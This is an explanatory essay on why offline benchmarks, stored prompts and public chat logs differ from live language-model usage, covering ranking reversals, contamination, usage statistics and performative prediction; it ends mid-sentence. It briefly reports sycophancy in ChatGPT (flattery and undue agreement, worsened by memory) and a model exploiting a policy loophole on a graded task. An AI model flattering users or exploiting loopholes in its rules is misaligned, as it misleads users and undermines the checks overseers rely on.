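# How Offline Tests of Language Models Differ from Real Use, and What Follows When Models Are Optimised on Them

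## What an offline proxy stands in for

A large language model is a program that builds a reply to a conversation using the probabilities it assigns to each possible next fragment of text. The public uses these models through products such as ChatGPT and Claude. A deployed model's live usage distribution is the mix of requests people send to it, including their contexts and relative frequencies. Developers have to train a new model and choose between candidate versions before it has any live traffic, so they rely on offline proxies. An offline proxy is any data set, simulator or score that takes the place of live use in judging or training a model. Examples include an exam with an answer key, a store of old user prompts, and a second language model that plays the part of the user.

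### How a model reaches its users

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next fragment of text across a very large collection of documents. The pretrained model can continue a document but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Post-training adds these abilities, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does it. OpenAI starts with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, OpenAI rates them using a set of reward signals (scores that training pushes a model to raise), and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative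 weights shape the model's final behaviour.

Before release, OpenAI ran the candidate model through test sets for mathematics, coding, chat and personality, had experienced staff converse with it, and checked it for safety. It then ran a small A/B test, a live experiment that randomly assigns users to different versions and compares outcomes. This was the only step in which ordinary users tried the candidate. OpenAI wrote that it treats the offline tests as "a proxy for how useful our model is for our users".

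Developers use offline tests because live testing is slow and its mistakes affect users. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* sets out the trade-offs. An A/B test takes days or weeks, needs enough traffic, and covers only changes already deployed. Monitoring a live system finds problems after users have encountered them. Complaints and thumbs-down clicks are sparse and come from a self-selected few, while trained human raters are slow and relatively expensive. An automated test can run on thousands of tasks after every software change, without involving users. Reinforcement learning also needs offline scoring because a training run requires a score for each response it samples, and no live experiment could deliver scores that quickly.

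Privacy is another reason, because developers cannot freely use the real conversations they hold, and outsiders mostly cannot see them at all. Even the developer's own view of live use is incomplete. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) studied about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations at OpenAI, all from people who allow their data to be used to improve models. They left out temporary chats, business accounts, traffic from other companies' software and conversations with attached files.

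Controlled tests are convenient, but they may not resemble the real use they stand in for. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) conclude that tests before deployment are valuable but mostly run in settings that cannot account for real-world dynamics. Anthropic warns that automated tests can create false confidence if they do not match real usage.

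### Live value and proxy score

To say what "match" means, some notation helps. Let x be everything the model receives before it replies. That includes the conversation prefix (a conversation up to and including one user message, with everything after it removed) and any surrounding instructions, files and tools. Let P be the live usage distribution over such inputs, and let y be the response that a model π writes to x. Let u(x, y) be how useful that response is to the person who asked, on a scale from 0 to 1. The live value of the model is its average usefulness over live requests:

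V(π) = E[u(x, y)], with x drawn from P and y drawn from π given x.

The proxy score has the same form, with two substitutions:

S(π) = E[m(x, y)], with x drawn from Q and y drawn from π given x.

Q is the distribution of test inputs, and m is whatever the grader measures, which might be a match with the answer key, whether software tests pass, or another model's rating. Nobody observes u directly. Even a live experiment, which has the right inputs, records some m, such as clicks or completed tasks.

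Most test sets come with no explicit Q. The evaluator gives every question equal weight in the average, which implicitly assumes that the questions are a fair sample of the use one cares about. *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues, 2024) made this point early and added that the assumption is generally false, since each application has its own mix of questions.

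Some proxies also replace the response y. Many preference data sets pair each prompt with two stored responses, so the model under test doesn't write its own. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) compares the average loss on stored responses with the average loss on the model's own responses to the same prompts. If the loss lies between 0 and L, the two averages differ by at most 2L times the total variation distance between the two response distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. This distance can be large, in which case the bound helps only modestly. Stored responses cannot show, for example, how often the model itself asks a clarifying question before answering.

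### A ranking that reverses

Suppose live use consists of only two kinds of request, mathematics and writing, and the grader measures usefulness perfectly. Model A is better at mathematics and model B at writing.

| | Maths | Writing | Test set, 80% maths | Live traffic, 10% maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Model B | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

On the test set A scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84 and B scores 0.72, so a developer who trusts the test would release A. In live traffic A is worth 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.63, and B is worth 0.79. The developer has picked the worse model even though every entry in the two subject columns is accurate. The models tie when mathematics makes up half of the requests, and A is better only above that share. A developer who knew the live shares could correct the test score with importance weights, which count each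 test item more or less heavily to match its frequency in live use.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, prove a condition under which no such reversal can happen. They place questions on a difficulty axis from 0 to 1 and measure the mismatch between test and target by the 1-Wasserstein distance W, the smallest average distance the test questions would have to move along the axis to match the target distribution. If the performance gap between two models changes by at most L per unit of difficulty, then their gap on the test differs from their gap on the target by at most L × W. The test therefore ranks the two models in the right order whenever their gap on the target is larger than L × W.

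The same calculation applies to the example if writing is placed at 0 and mathematics at 1. A's lead over B runs from −0.2 to +0.2, so L is 0.4. Seventy per cent of the test has to move the whole length of the axis, so W is 0.7, and the product is 0.28. B's live lead of 0.16 is smaller than that, so the guarantee does not apply. The lead shifts from 0.12 for A to 0.16 for B, a change of 0.28, which is the largest the bound allows.

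Sun and colleagues found that 10 of 25 popular benchmarks had difficulties at a distance of 0.10 or more from an even spread. They use an even spread as a neutral default when the target is unknown, but live traffic may not be evenly spread. The finding therefore shows that many benchmarks have more items at some levels of difficulty than others, but not how far they are from real use. Ailem and colleagues, working with models of the GPT-4 generation, reweighted the items of four benchmarks and saw models move by as many as five places in the rankings. Under 100,000 random weightings of ANLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another, the top two models changed places about half the time, as one would expect if they were nearly tied. On a news summarisation benchmark, the order almost never changed. The wrong mix of items can distort the ranking when models have different strengths,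 but has little effect when one model is better at nearly everything.

### Four sources of error

The example isolates one way a proxy can go wrong. To describe the others, we split the input x into a request r and its context c, which includes earlier turns, stored facts about the user, tools and instructions. The proxy can have the wrong frequencies of requests, the wrong context for each request, or the wrong measure m. It can also go wrong because P depends on which model is live. If we change these four things one at a time, from the proxy's version to the live version, we split S − V into four terms that sum to it exactly. Terms with opposite signs can cancel, so a proxy score may be close to the live value by luck.

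The case of models A and B involves a wrong mix of requests. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) reports a real case, from an assistant that looks up answers in a collection of documents. It compares synthetic test questions, which were spread over the whole collection, with questions that real users gave in a survey before deployment, which clustered on routine matters such as class schedules and exam deadlines. A trivial system that always returns the same five most requested pages scores 0.545 on the users' questions and 0.233 on the synthetic ones, a difference that search ability cannot explain because the system does no searching.

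An offline test can keep the requests from real use but omit the context around them. Anthropic advises that the agent under test (the model together with the software that feeds it inputs and runs its tools) should work roughly as it does in production. OpenAI reported cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy (flattery and undue agreement) worse, though it had no evidence of a general effect. A test without memory would miss those cases. Context can matter more than the mix of requests. When Williams and colleagues traced the errors in their forecasts for GPT-5.4, the largest came from differences between the simulated and real environments, such as tools that behaved differently, and shifts in the conversations accounted for less.

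The measure of quality can be wrong even when every input is right. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task on which its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy. The grader recorded a failure, although the solution would have left the user better off. On CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, the same model first scored 42%. One grader had rejected 96.12 because the answer key gave 96.124991…, and some tasks were ambiguous or impossible to reproduce exactly. After the researchers fixed these problems and gave the model less restrictive software to work in, it scored 95%, so part of the gain came from the change in context. A measure can also be accurate but measure something other than what the user needs. An agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts succeeds three times in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75³), and the lower figure is the relevant one for a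 customer who needs it to work every time.

Changes in usage that respond to the model are harder to see in advance, because they begin with the release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) notes that any deployment may shift what people send, especially if they adapt to what the new model can do. In the notation above, P becomes P(π), and no fixed Q can equal it for every candidate. V can also rise because users give up on a task the model does poorly. Suppose the developer releases B and some of its mathematics users give up because it is weaker than they need, so that the share of mathematics falls from 10% to 5%. B's live value rises from 0.79 to 0.795, because the average covers only the requests that people still send. Traffic also changes for reasons unrelated to the model, such as a school term or a news event, which simply leaves an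 older test set with the wrong mix of requests.

### Contamination and sampling noise

Two other faults can distort a score even when the proxy matches live use in every respect. One is sampling noise, which arises because a test has finitely many questions and a model's answers vary from run to run. If the test set in the example has 1,000 questions marked right or wrong, A's 0.84 carries a 95% interval of roughly 0.82 to 0.86. With 100,000 questions, the interval shrinks to about 0.838 to 0.842. A's live value of 0.63 is far outside both intervals, so the larger test makes the estimate of A's proxy score more precise without bringing it closer to the live value.

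NIST's *New Report*, a summary from February 2026, separates two targets that evaluators often treat as one: accuracy on the questions in a benchmark, and accuracy across the larger universe of similar questions. Estimates of the second have wider uncertainty intervals, and some pairs of models differ clearly on the first but not on the second. The larger universe still consists of questions like those in the benchmark, so even a perfect estimate of accuracy across it may not describe accuracy in real use.

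Contamination means the model saw test questions or answers during training. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, from the same month, concerns a set of software repair tasks taken from public code. Every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the human-written fix, or exact details of the problem text, for some tasks. OpenAI also found evidence that models succeed more often on problems they have seen, and concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure to it. Fresh tasks of the same kind would reveal that inflation, but they would not correct a wrong mix, because every new sample from the same Q would repeat it.

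### Representative tests and stress tests

Tests sometimes differ from real use on purpose. Williams and colleagues distinguish two aims of testing before release. One is to find out what goes wrong in ordinary use and at what prevalence, meaning the share of responses in which a given behaviour occurs. A representative test serves this aim and needs Q to be close to P. The other is to see how a model behaves in situations that are very unlikely in live traffic. A stress test serves this aim, and its designers fill Q with attacks, emergencies and known weak spots because a representative sample would contain hardly any. OpenAI's example is a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. A representative test of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including it.

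Converting between a model's failure rate in a particular situation and its failure rate in live use requires knowing how common that situation is. Suppose a model fails in 5% of trials in a dangerous situation that makes up one in 100,000 live conversations. It then fails this way in one live conversation in two million. Williams and colleagues tested how well OpenAI's collection of difficult prompts, taken from conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved, predicts how common behaviours are in live use. Among behaviours whose live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the collection predicted the direction of change correctly 54% of the time, little better than chance. This is evidence against using the collection to forecast live rates, but not against using it as a stress test.

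A clean test result can also be mistaken for evidence of safety in real use. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the example of AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. If a model produces no harmful output on any of them, the 95% upper bound on its rate of harm is 0.57% for requests like AdvBench's. Without an assumption linking the test distribution Q to the deployment distribution P, the result puts no upper limit on the rate of harm in deployment, because the model could respond harmfully to requests that are common among users but almost never sampled by the test. Kaur also compared AdvBench and a similar set with 9,089 real user queries. The test prompts had a textual similarity score of about 0.18 with one another and about 0.06 with the queries. This difference from ordinary traffic is not a defect in a stress test, which should instead resemble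 real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare the test prompts with.

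## What people ask models and what test sets contain

Before 2025, the companies that hold people's conversations with language models had published little about them, which made it hard to compare tests with ordinary use. In September 2025, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) described a random sample from ChatGPT's consumer plans between May 2024 and mid-2025. The sample contained one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations. A second sample contained 1.58 million messages from about 130,000 users. A language model assigned every message to a category, using up to ten earlier messages as context, so the researchers never read the text.

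Three categories covered nearly 80% of ChatGPT use. By mid-2025, practical guidance, which includes tutoring, how-to advice and ideas, made up about 29% of messages, and writing and seeking information made up about 24% each. In two thirds of writing requests, users asked ChatGPT to edit, translate or summarise text they supplied. Across the whole period, tutoring and teaching accounted for 10.2% of messages, computer programming for 4.2% and mathematical calculation for 3%. Users asked for information or advice in about 49% of messages, asked the model to produce something in 40%, and expressed a thought or feeling without requesting anything in 11%.

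The share of work-related messages fell from 47% in June 2024 to 27% a year later. Their daily number rose from 213 million to 716 million over the same period, but other use grew faster.

OpenAI now regularly publishes similar figures under the name Signals, based on a sample of a million messages a month. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, reports figures for September 2026 from the October release. Practical guidance made up 28.1% of messages, writing 21.4%, images and other media 8.8%, and help with programming, mathematics and data analysis 4.6%. Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Data*, reports that information-seeking was about level with writing, at one message in five.

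Work accounted for 32.2% of messages in the same month. This is not necessarily a recovery from the 27% of June 2025, because the two numbers come from different series. *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI restated the earlier months when it enlarged the sample. The restated series puts work at 51.6% in July 2024, against 47% for June 2024 in the original study, so a difference of a few points between the two series may come from the method alone.

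### Chat, programming interfaces and coding agents

These figures describe people chatting on personal accounts. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans. It omits enterprise accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so OpenAI warns that it probably underrepresents business and technical use. Signals also leaves out minors, deleted accounts and people who do not let OpenAI train on their data. Chatterji and colleagues made the same exclusions and also dropped anyone who used ChatGPT without logging in. The mix of requests varies even among personal plans. In September 2026, about three quarters of requests on the Free plan were unrelated to work, compared with 57.6% on the low-cost Go plan.

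The omission of Codex matters more when one counts output than when one counts users. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that fewer than 1% of individual users, and 17.3% of users in organisations, had used Codex in the 28 days to 11 June 2026. But a coding agent writes a great deal of text per request. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reports that Codex produced 64% of the tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes) that enterprise customers received from Codex and ChatGPT combined in June. A study of chat messages therefore misses most of this output.

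Anthropic reports usage separately for different products. In its *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), explanations were the most common result of conversations in chat or in Cowork, its agent for longer tasks (17%), followed by documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). Code and other technical work made up about a sixth. Personal use accounted for around 35% of these conversations on weekdays and just under half at weekends. Its share was smaller in the coding agent Claude Code and in requests through the API, the interface through which other software sends prompts to a model. In September 2025, Anthropic had found that coding and office administration made up a larger share of API traffic than of use on its chat site.

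The measured share of coding depends heavily on who measures it and how. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* reports that coding made up 35% of Claude use in February 2026, about double the share of technical outputs in June. Part of that difference probably comes from definitions, since an explanation of an error message counts as a coding task but not as a piece of code. Chatterji and colleagues contrast ChatGPT's 4.2% with an earlier figure of 33% for Claude, and attribute the gap partly to differences between the two products' users. They also note that the Claude figure covers only conversations that might involve an occupation. Technical help made up just over 10% of work-related ChatGPT messages in July 2025, so the gap is considerably smaller, though still present, when both figures are based on work use.

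People also make the same request differently in different products. The median conversation that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt. Anthropic also rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how much each conversation left to the model's judgement, and Claude Code averaged 0.37 points higher. About a third of that difference came from Claude Code users wanting different kinds of output, and the rest came from users delegating more when they wanted the same kind. If a developer tested a coding agent on chat logs with the right topics, the conversations would still differ from real use in their number of turns and in how much users delegate.

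### Benchmarks beside real requests

*Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, by Justin Miller and Wenjia Tang, compares how people use language models with what benchmarks test. Miller and Tang combined a survey of more than 18,000 Danish workers with Anthropic data that matched over four million prompts to job tasks in O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. The 100 most common tasks covered more than half of the prompts. Miller and Tang sorted these tasks into six capabilities, placing some tasks under more than one. Technical assistance was the most common at 65.1%, followed by reviewing work (for example, checking a report for tone and clarity) at 58.9%. Generating text, summarising, retrieving information and structuring data were less common. Miller summarises the paper in the University of Sydney's *What are people actually doing with AI?*.

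They then went through the benchmarks that the main developers report. For four of the capabilities, they found at least one reasonable match. For retrieving information, one match was SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with free-text answers. They found no reasonable match for reviewing work or for structuring data, which includes jobs like reformatting a list of references.

The ranking of the six capabilities reflects how people used Claude in early 2025 more than how they use chatbots in general, because the prompts came from one product and the matching to occupations favours work-related requests. On ChatGPT, technical help is a small category. The finding about reviewing work is more likely to apply to other chatbots, because editing or critiquing supplied text was also the most common kind of writing request in the ChatGPT study. The missing benchmark would therefore matter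 to users of both products. Miller and Tang's survey of benchmarks dates from May 2025. It records which capabilities had a test, but does not measure how much the mix of test questions differed from the mix of requests.

Liu, Xie and Jiang (2026), in *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change*, measured how far a benchmark's questions differ from those people ask, for one subject. They took 1,706 real questions from the public chat log WildChat, 1,331 from another log, LMSYS-Chat-1M, and 3,033 that members of the French public put to a climate chatbot. They compared these with 3,083 questions from the benchmark ClimaQA, whose makers used language models to generate questions from graduate textbooks and had experts annotate a smaller part. A language model labelled each question by topic, user intent and the form of answer it called for. A question could have up to three labels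 of each kind, ranked by relevance. When it had three, the first counted for a half, the second for a third and the last for a sixth.

Atmospheric science's share of the benchmark was about 63 percentage points larger than its share of real questions. Users often asked about climate policy and the energy transition, but these topics were almost absent from the benchmark. Up to 60% of the benchmark was fact lookup, roughly 40 points more than in real use, where people more often wanted advice or help with writing. Users mostly wanted paragraphs and lists, while the benchmark mostly required a single value, a brief statement or a multiple-choice answer. For a single answer format, the gap between the benchmark and real use was as large as 37 points.

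A 63-point difference on one topic means the total variation distance between the two topic mixes is at least 0.63. On a score from 0 to 1, the wrong topic mix could therefore shift a model's average by 0.63 or more in the worst case. The actual shift depends on how much the model's performance varies between topics, which Liu and colleagues did not measure because they compared questions without scoring answers.

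Importance weighting would correct only part of the mismatch. It can reduce the influence of atmospheric science questions, but it cannot add the energy policy questions that the benchmark mostly lacks. Liu and colleagues also repeated the comparison within atmospheric science and found that the differences in intent and answer form remained, so correcting the mix of topics would not remove them.

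The study covers only one family of benchmark questions, and questions from graduate textbooks were always likely to differ from what the public asks. Its sample of real use also has weaknesses, since half comes from a specialised chatbot and half from public logs whose users chose to take part. However, the three sources cover topics in similar proportions. The cosine similarity between each pair, which equals 1 when the proportions are identical, ranged from 0.94 to 0.98.

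### Public chat logs as a substitute

Outside researchers cannot see a company's traffic, so they often use public logs as their sample of real use. The three best-known logs come from projects that each reached users in a different way.

WildChat contains conversations with a free chatbot that ran on OpenAI's models and was hosted on the machine-learning site Hugging Face. In return for access, users agreed to let their conversations be collected and published anonymously. The extended release covers April 2023 to July 2025. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations from free websites where visitors could try many models. One of the sites also let them compare two answers side by side and vote between them. Some visitors came to test models, so their prompts may look more like test questions than ordinary requests do. ShareGPT contains ChatGPT conversations that users chose to share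 through a browser extension. People presumably share the conversations they find impressive or funny, so dull and abandoned ones are probably underrepresented.

Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, compared WildChat with complete ChatGPT histories. They paid 300 people in the United States and four European countries to request their data from OpenAI under European privacy law and donate it. Donors needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. Of WildChat's 2.64 million users, nearly 95% had a single conversation, and only 837 met these requirements.

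Even those 837 used the chatbot differently from the donors. A random sample of 300 of them had nearly as many conversations per user as the donors (418 against 461), but their conversations averaged 2.6 exchanges against the donors' 6.0. They also lasted an average of 0.4 hours from start to finish, against 16.6 hours for donors, who presumably returned to old conversations. WildChat therefore contains few of the long conversations in which a model has to keep track of what came before. Its users also knew in advance that others would read their messages, which may have changed what they wrote, whereas the donors wrote most of their messages before anyone asked for them.

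The donated histories are also biased. The donors were experienced users, 61% of them men, whom Karnam and colleagues recruited through a paid survey site, and people with something to hide could decline. At least one finding also holds in a very different sample. Health was the most common topic in the donated histories, at 10.1% of conversations, and Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, which follows an opt-in panel of 73,852 people in the United States, also found that about one conversation in ten was mainly about health. OpenAI's broad categories obscure how common health questions are, because they sort messages by the kind of help sought and split health questions between guidance and information-seeking.

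Heavy users have an outsized effect on WildChat. If the 300 sampled users are typical of all 837, the group makes up about 0.03% of WildChat's users but sent roughly 7% of its conversations. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) examined more than 500,000 English conversations from the first WildChat release and found that over a third involved fiction, including fan fiction, role play and erotica. Power users dominated this material. Some sent slightly altered versions of one prompt for months, and one user revised the same time-travel story across more than 30 conversations. In OpenAI's study, fiction was the least common of five kinds of writing request, so it made up at most a fifth of writing requests, or about 7% of all messages even when writing was at its peak.

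Near-copies also make a test set's results less precise than its size suggests. Suppose 1,000 stored prompts come in batches of 30 variants, and a model's results within a batch have a correlation of 0.5. The standard correction for clustered samples divides 1,000 by 1 + 29 × 0.5, so the results are only about as precise as those from 65 independent prompts. Removing the copies fixes this but also discards real use, because a person who sends 30 versions of a prompt has made 30 requests. Whether to keep them depends on whether the test should represent messages or people. Chatterji and colleagues drew a sample for each purpose, one in proportion to message volume and the other limited to six messages per user.

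In *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026) used the same categories to compare WildChat with OpenAI's own figures. They classified 37,845 conversations from Australian users and compared the results with an earlier Signals release covering the whole world.

| Share of use | WildChat, Australia | Signals, worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| Related to work | 61.1% | 37.3% |
| Asks the model to produce something | 74.8% | 39.8% |
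| Asks for information or advice | 13.9% | 42.1% |
| Writing | 33.2% | 28.1% |
| Practical guidance | 14.7% | 28.8% |
| Self-expression | 16.7% | 7.5% |

Ma and colleagues suggest that the differences may reflect a distinctively Australian way of using ChatGPT, but caution that the data sources, periods and users differ. Their other results suggest that WildChat itself is part of the explanation. They classified 8,000 WildChat conversations from each of four other countries, and the work share was above the worldwide Signals figure in all four, ranging from 40.9% in the United Kingdom to 83.8% in China. Definitions may also contribute, because Ma and colleagues describe work as including academic and technical activity, whereas OpenAI classifies messages by whether they are likely to be part of someone's employment.

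Self-expression mostly stayed below 10% of the Australian data until late 2024, then reached 60% in June 2025. A few new heavy users could explain this jump as easily as a change in national habits. A test of how a model handles ordinary advice would find about half as many relevant requests in a sample from this log as in a sample of live traffic of the same size. The log might still predict how often a model fails, since a failure may be equally common in both mixes.

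### Frequency and importance

Everything so far counts messages, conversations or users, and one can object that none of these says how much a request matters. A question about a drug interaction and a request for a limerick each count once. The objection is correct, and the notation for live value can accommodate it. Let w(x) be how much is at stake in request x. The weighted live value is then

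V_w(π) = E[w(x) u(x, y)] / E[w(x)],

which equals the ordinary V when every request has the same weight. In the earlier example, model B was better than model A with mathematics at 10% of live traffic, and the two tied at 50%. If each mathematics request matters nine times as much as a writing request, its weighted share is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.9), which is exactly a half. Above a factor of nine, A becomes the better choice with no change in what anyone asks.

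No usage study records the weight w, and the available substitutes are rough. Anthropic found that work conversations tend to use more tokens when they match better-paid occupations. Marketing managers earn about twice as much as editors, and conversations about their tasks use about 2.5 times as many tokens. But pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, and conversations about pharmacists' tasks use only about a twentieth as many tokens. Weighting by tokens would also shift a test set sharply towards software, because a typical app-building conversation uses around fifteen times as many tokens as a typical explanation. A short answer about a dose can matter more than a long program, and neither wages nor tokens measure how much harm a mistake would do.

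Risk is the other reason to look beyond each topic's share of messages. Relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of ChatGPT messages in the 2025 study. At June 2025 volume, that is about 50 million messages a day, and if the model handled one in a thousand of them badly, it would give 50,000 bad replies daily. A representative test of 1,000 messages would include only about 19 on this subject, so a developer has to test such messages separately. As with any stress test, the developer then needs to know what share of traffic these messages make up to turn the result into a failure rate in real use, so concern about rare, serious requests makes frequency data more useful.

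By the same reasoning, a benchmark's mix of questions could justifiably differ from live use if its designers chose the mix based on what is at stake. The benchmarks in these comparisons show little sign of having been designed this way. ClimaQA's topics follow the textbooks its questions came from, and Miller attributes the developers' choice of tests largely to what is easy to score.

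## How usage changes after a proxy is fixed

Even if a test set matched live traffic exactly when a developer built it, the match would not last. New people start using the product and ask for different things, and existing users change their habits. The developer's changes to the model or the product around it also affect what people ask. If newcomers drive the change, the developer can update the test set with their prompts, but nobody can collect in advance the prompts that an unreleased model will attract.

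Some simple accounting separates new users from changed habits. Let P₀ be the mix of requests when the developer collected the test set. At a later date newcomers send a share s of all requests, with mix N, and existing users send the rest, with mix E. The mix has then changed by

P₁ − P₀ = s(N − P₀) + (1 − s)(E − P₀).

The term s(N − P₀) is the effect of new users, and (1 − s)(E − P₀) is the change among existing users. Suppose mathematics initially made up 10% of requests. New users now send half of all requests, and 30% of theirs are mathematics, while the share among existing users has risen from 10% to 12%. Mathematics now makes up 21% of all requests, and new users account for 10 of the 11 added percentage points. E can also change because some existing users leave, even if those who stay behave as before, so a study of habits has to follow individuals. The model's influence is the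 hardest to isolate because it affects both N and E.

### New users and old habits

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot from April to September 2024, and sampled about 1,000 conversations a day to track the overall trend. A language model sorted the conversations into nine kinds of intent. Over the six months, looking up facts fell from 62.4% of conversations to 49.2%, and finding a website fell from 5.3% to 1.7%. Requests to generate text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. The combined share of fact and website lookups fell by 16.8 percentage points, so the total variation distance between a test set frozen in early April and late September's traffic would have been at least 0.168, counting only differences in intent.

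Individual users' messages became 6–10% more complex, as measured by sentence length, which was about a third of the change across the whole population. The difference between frequent and occasional users was about ten times as large as the change within individuals, and it was present from their first conversations. Hicke and Tomlinson then grouped people who were active for only one to four days by the date they joined. Those who joined later already followed the overall trend, although they had hardly had time to form new habits.

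This is good evidence that new users drove the change in how people used Copilot, but the study's design probably exaggerates their share of it. To find people's first conversations, the researchers excluded everyone who had used Copilot in the first three months of 2024, and they drew the daily samples from the same filtered data. The "population" therefore contains no long-standing users, whose steadier habits would have slowed the trend. Copilot itself may also have changed between April and September, so differences between people who joined in those months may not be due only to the kind of person joining.

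Users settle especially quickly on how they word requests. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, studied about 140,000 conversations from 7,955 WildChat users. They separated the task in each opening message from the reusable wording around it, such as "please" or "can you". Among 2,032 long-term users, the number of different tasks grew linearly with the number of conversations, while the number of different wordings grew only logarithmically. The fitted curves give about 14 kinds of task after 20 conversations, but only three or four kinds of wording. Users did not converge on a shared style. An old sample of prompts may therefore still represent how existing users write long after it stops representing what they want done.

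Evidence is mixed on whether people use language models for a wider range of things over time. Copilot users' conversations covered 10–30% fewer kinds of intent and subject in the last quarter of their recorded history than in the first. Karnam and colleagues found the opposite in donated ChatGPT histories. They measured the spread of each person's topics using Shannon diversity, which rises when someone divides their conversations more evenly among more topics. The average rose from about 1.0 in May 2024 to 1.7 in mid-2025. If they used natural logarithms, that is equivalent to an increase from 2.7 equally common topics to 5.5.

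Several differences between the studies could explain this. The Copilot study lasted six months, whereas the ChatGPT donors had been active for nearly two years on average, during which ChatGPT gained a new default model and voice conversation. The donors were all established users, so people who tried ChatGPT and gave up are missing. Someone who talks to a chatbot more often will usually touch on more topics, so heavier use could account for part of the rise. The monthly averages include donors who started at different times, so they do not measure only change within individuals.

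New users therefore seem to cause more of the change over a few months than shifts in established users' habits do, though this is less certain over several years. A developer who updated a test set using only a fixed panel of established users would miss most of the shift that Hicke and Tomlinson observed.

### When the model changes what people ask

The ChatGPT histories show directly that a model can influence the messages it receives. Before GPT-4o was released in May 2024, about 11% of the conversations that Karnam and colleagues examined for this included a user message that took up a suggestion or question from the model. Afterwards, the share rose to almost 50%. Over the whole period, the model offered a way to continue in about 43% of exchanges, and users accepted a little over 40% of these offers, so a model that made different offers, or none, would have received different messages.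 These figures are approximate because GPT-4o labelled the exchanges, and its labels matched human ones 75% of the time.

A new model can also change users' settled habits of wording. Zhu and colleagues found 246 WildChat users who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 after it became available there. The wording changed more between their last GPT-3.5 conversations and their first GPT-4 conversations than it did among those last GPT-3.5 conversations. But the users chose when to switch, so a new kind of task may have prompted both the switch and the new wording.

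The theory of such effects is called performative prediction. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, introduced a distribution map, a function that assigns to each deployed model the data that result from deploying it. For a language model π, this is the live usage distribution P(π). Let V(π′ | π) be the average usefulness of a model π′ on the requests that people send while π is live. The live value of π is then V(π | π), and two definitions follow:

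- π is *performatively stable* if no other model π′ has a higher V(π′ | π). Re-measuring live traffic gives the developer no reason to replace it.
- π is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a higher live value on the traffic that it would itself attract.

Neither property implies the other, as models A and B from the earlier example show. A has a usefulness of 0.9 on mathematics and 0.6 on writing, and B has 0.7 and 0.8. If the developer measures the mix after each release and deploys whichever model scores better on it, the outcome depends on how users respond.

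| Response of users | Live model | Share of maths | Score of A | Score of B | Next release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bring more of what the model does well | A | 70% | 0.81 | 0.73 | A |
| Bring more of what the model does well | B | 10% | 0.63 | 0.79 | B |
| Ask again after poor answers | A | 40% | 0.72 | 0.76 | B |
| Ask again after poor answers | B | 60% | 0.78 | 0.74 | A |

If users bring more of the requests that the live model handles well, the developer keeps whichever model was deployed first, because it continues to score higher on current traffic. A developer who started with B would never find out that A scores 0.81 on the traffic it attracts, while B scores 0.79 on its own. If users repeat requests after poor answers, most of each model's requests come to be in the subject it is worse at. The developer then switches between A and B indefinitely, even though every measurement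 is accurate and recent.

The 2026 survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* describes this loop in general terms: developers optimise a model, the data shift once it is live, and the developers optimise again. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles on a stable model under two conditions. Small changes to the model must cause sufficiently small changes in the data, and the loss (the error that training reduces) must be smooth and strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped, with one lowest point and no flat stretches. If either condition fails, retraining may never settle. Neural networks generally do not have strongly convex losses, and replacing one finished model with another is not a small change, so the theorem gives little assurance about successive chatbot releases.

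Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that retraining can settle even when the model has a strong influence. The argument assumes that the outcome has a part the model cannot affect. The time people spend watching a video, for instance, depends partly on its quality and partly on how prominently the platform displays it, which in turn depends on the platform's own prediction. Let f\* be the stable part, f_t the model in round t, and α and β the strengths of the two influences. Retraining with a penalty δ on large predictions gives

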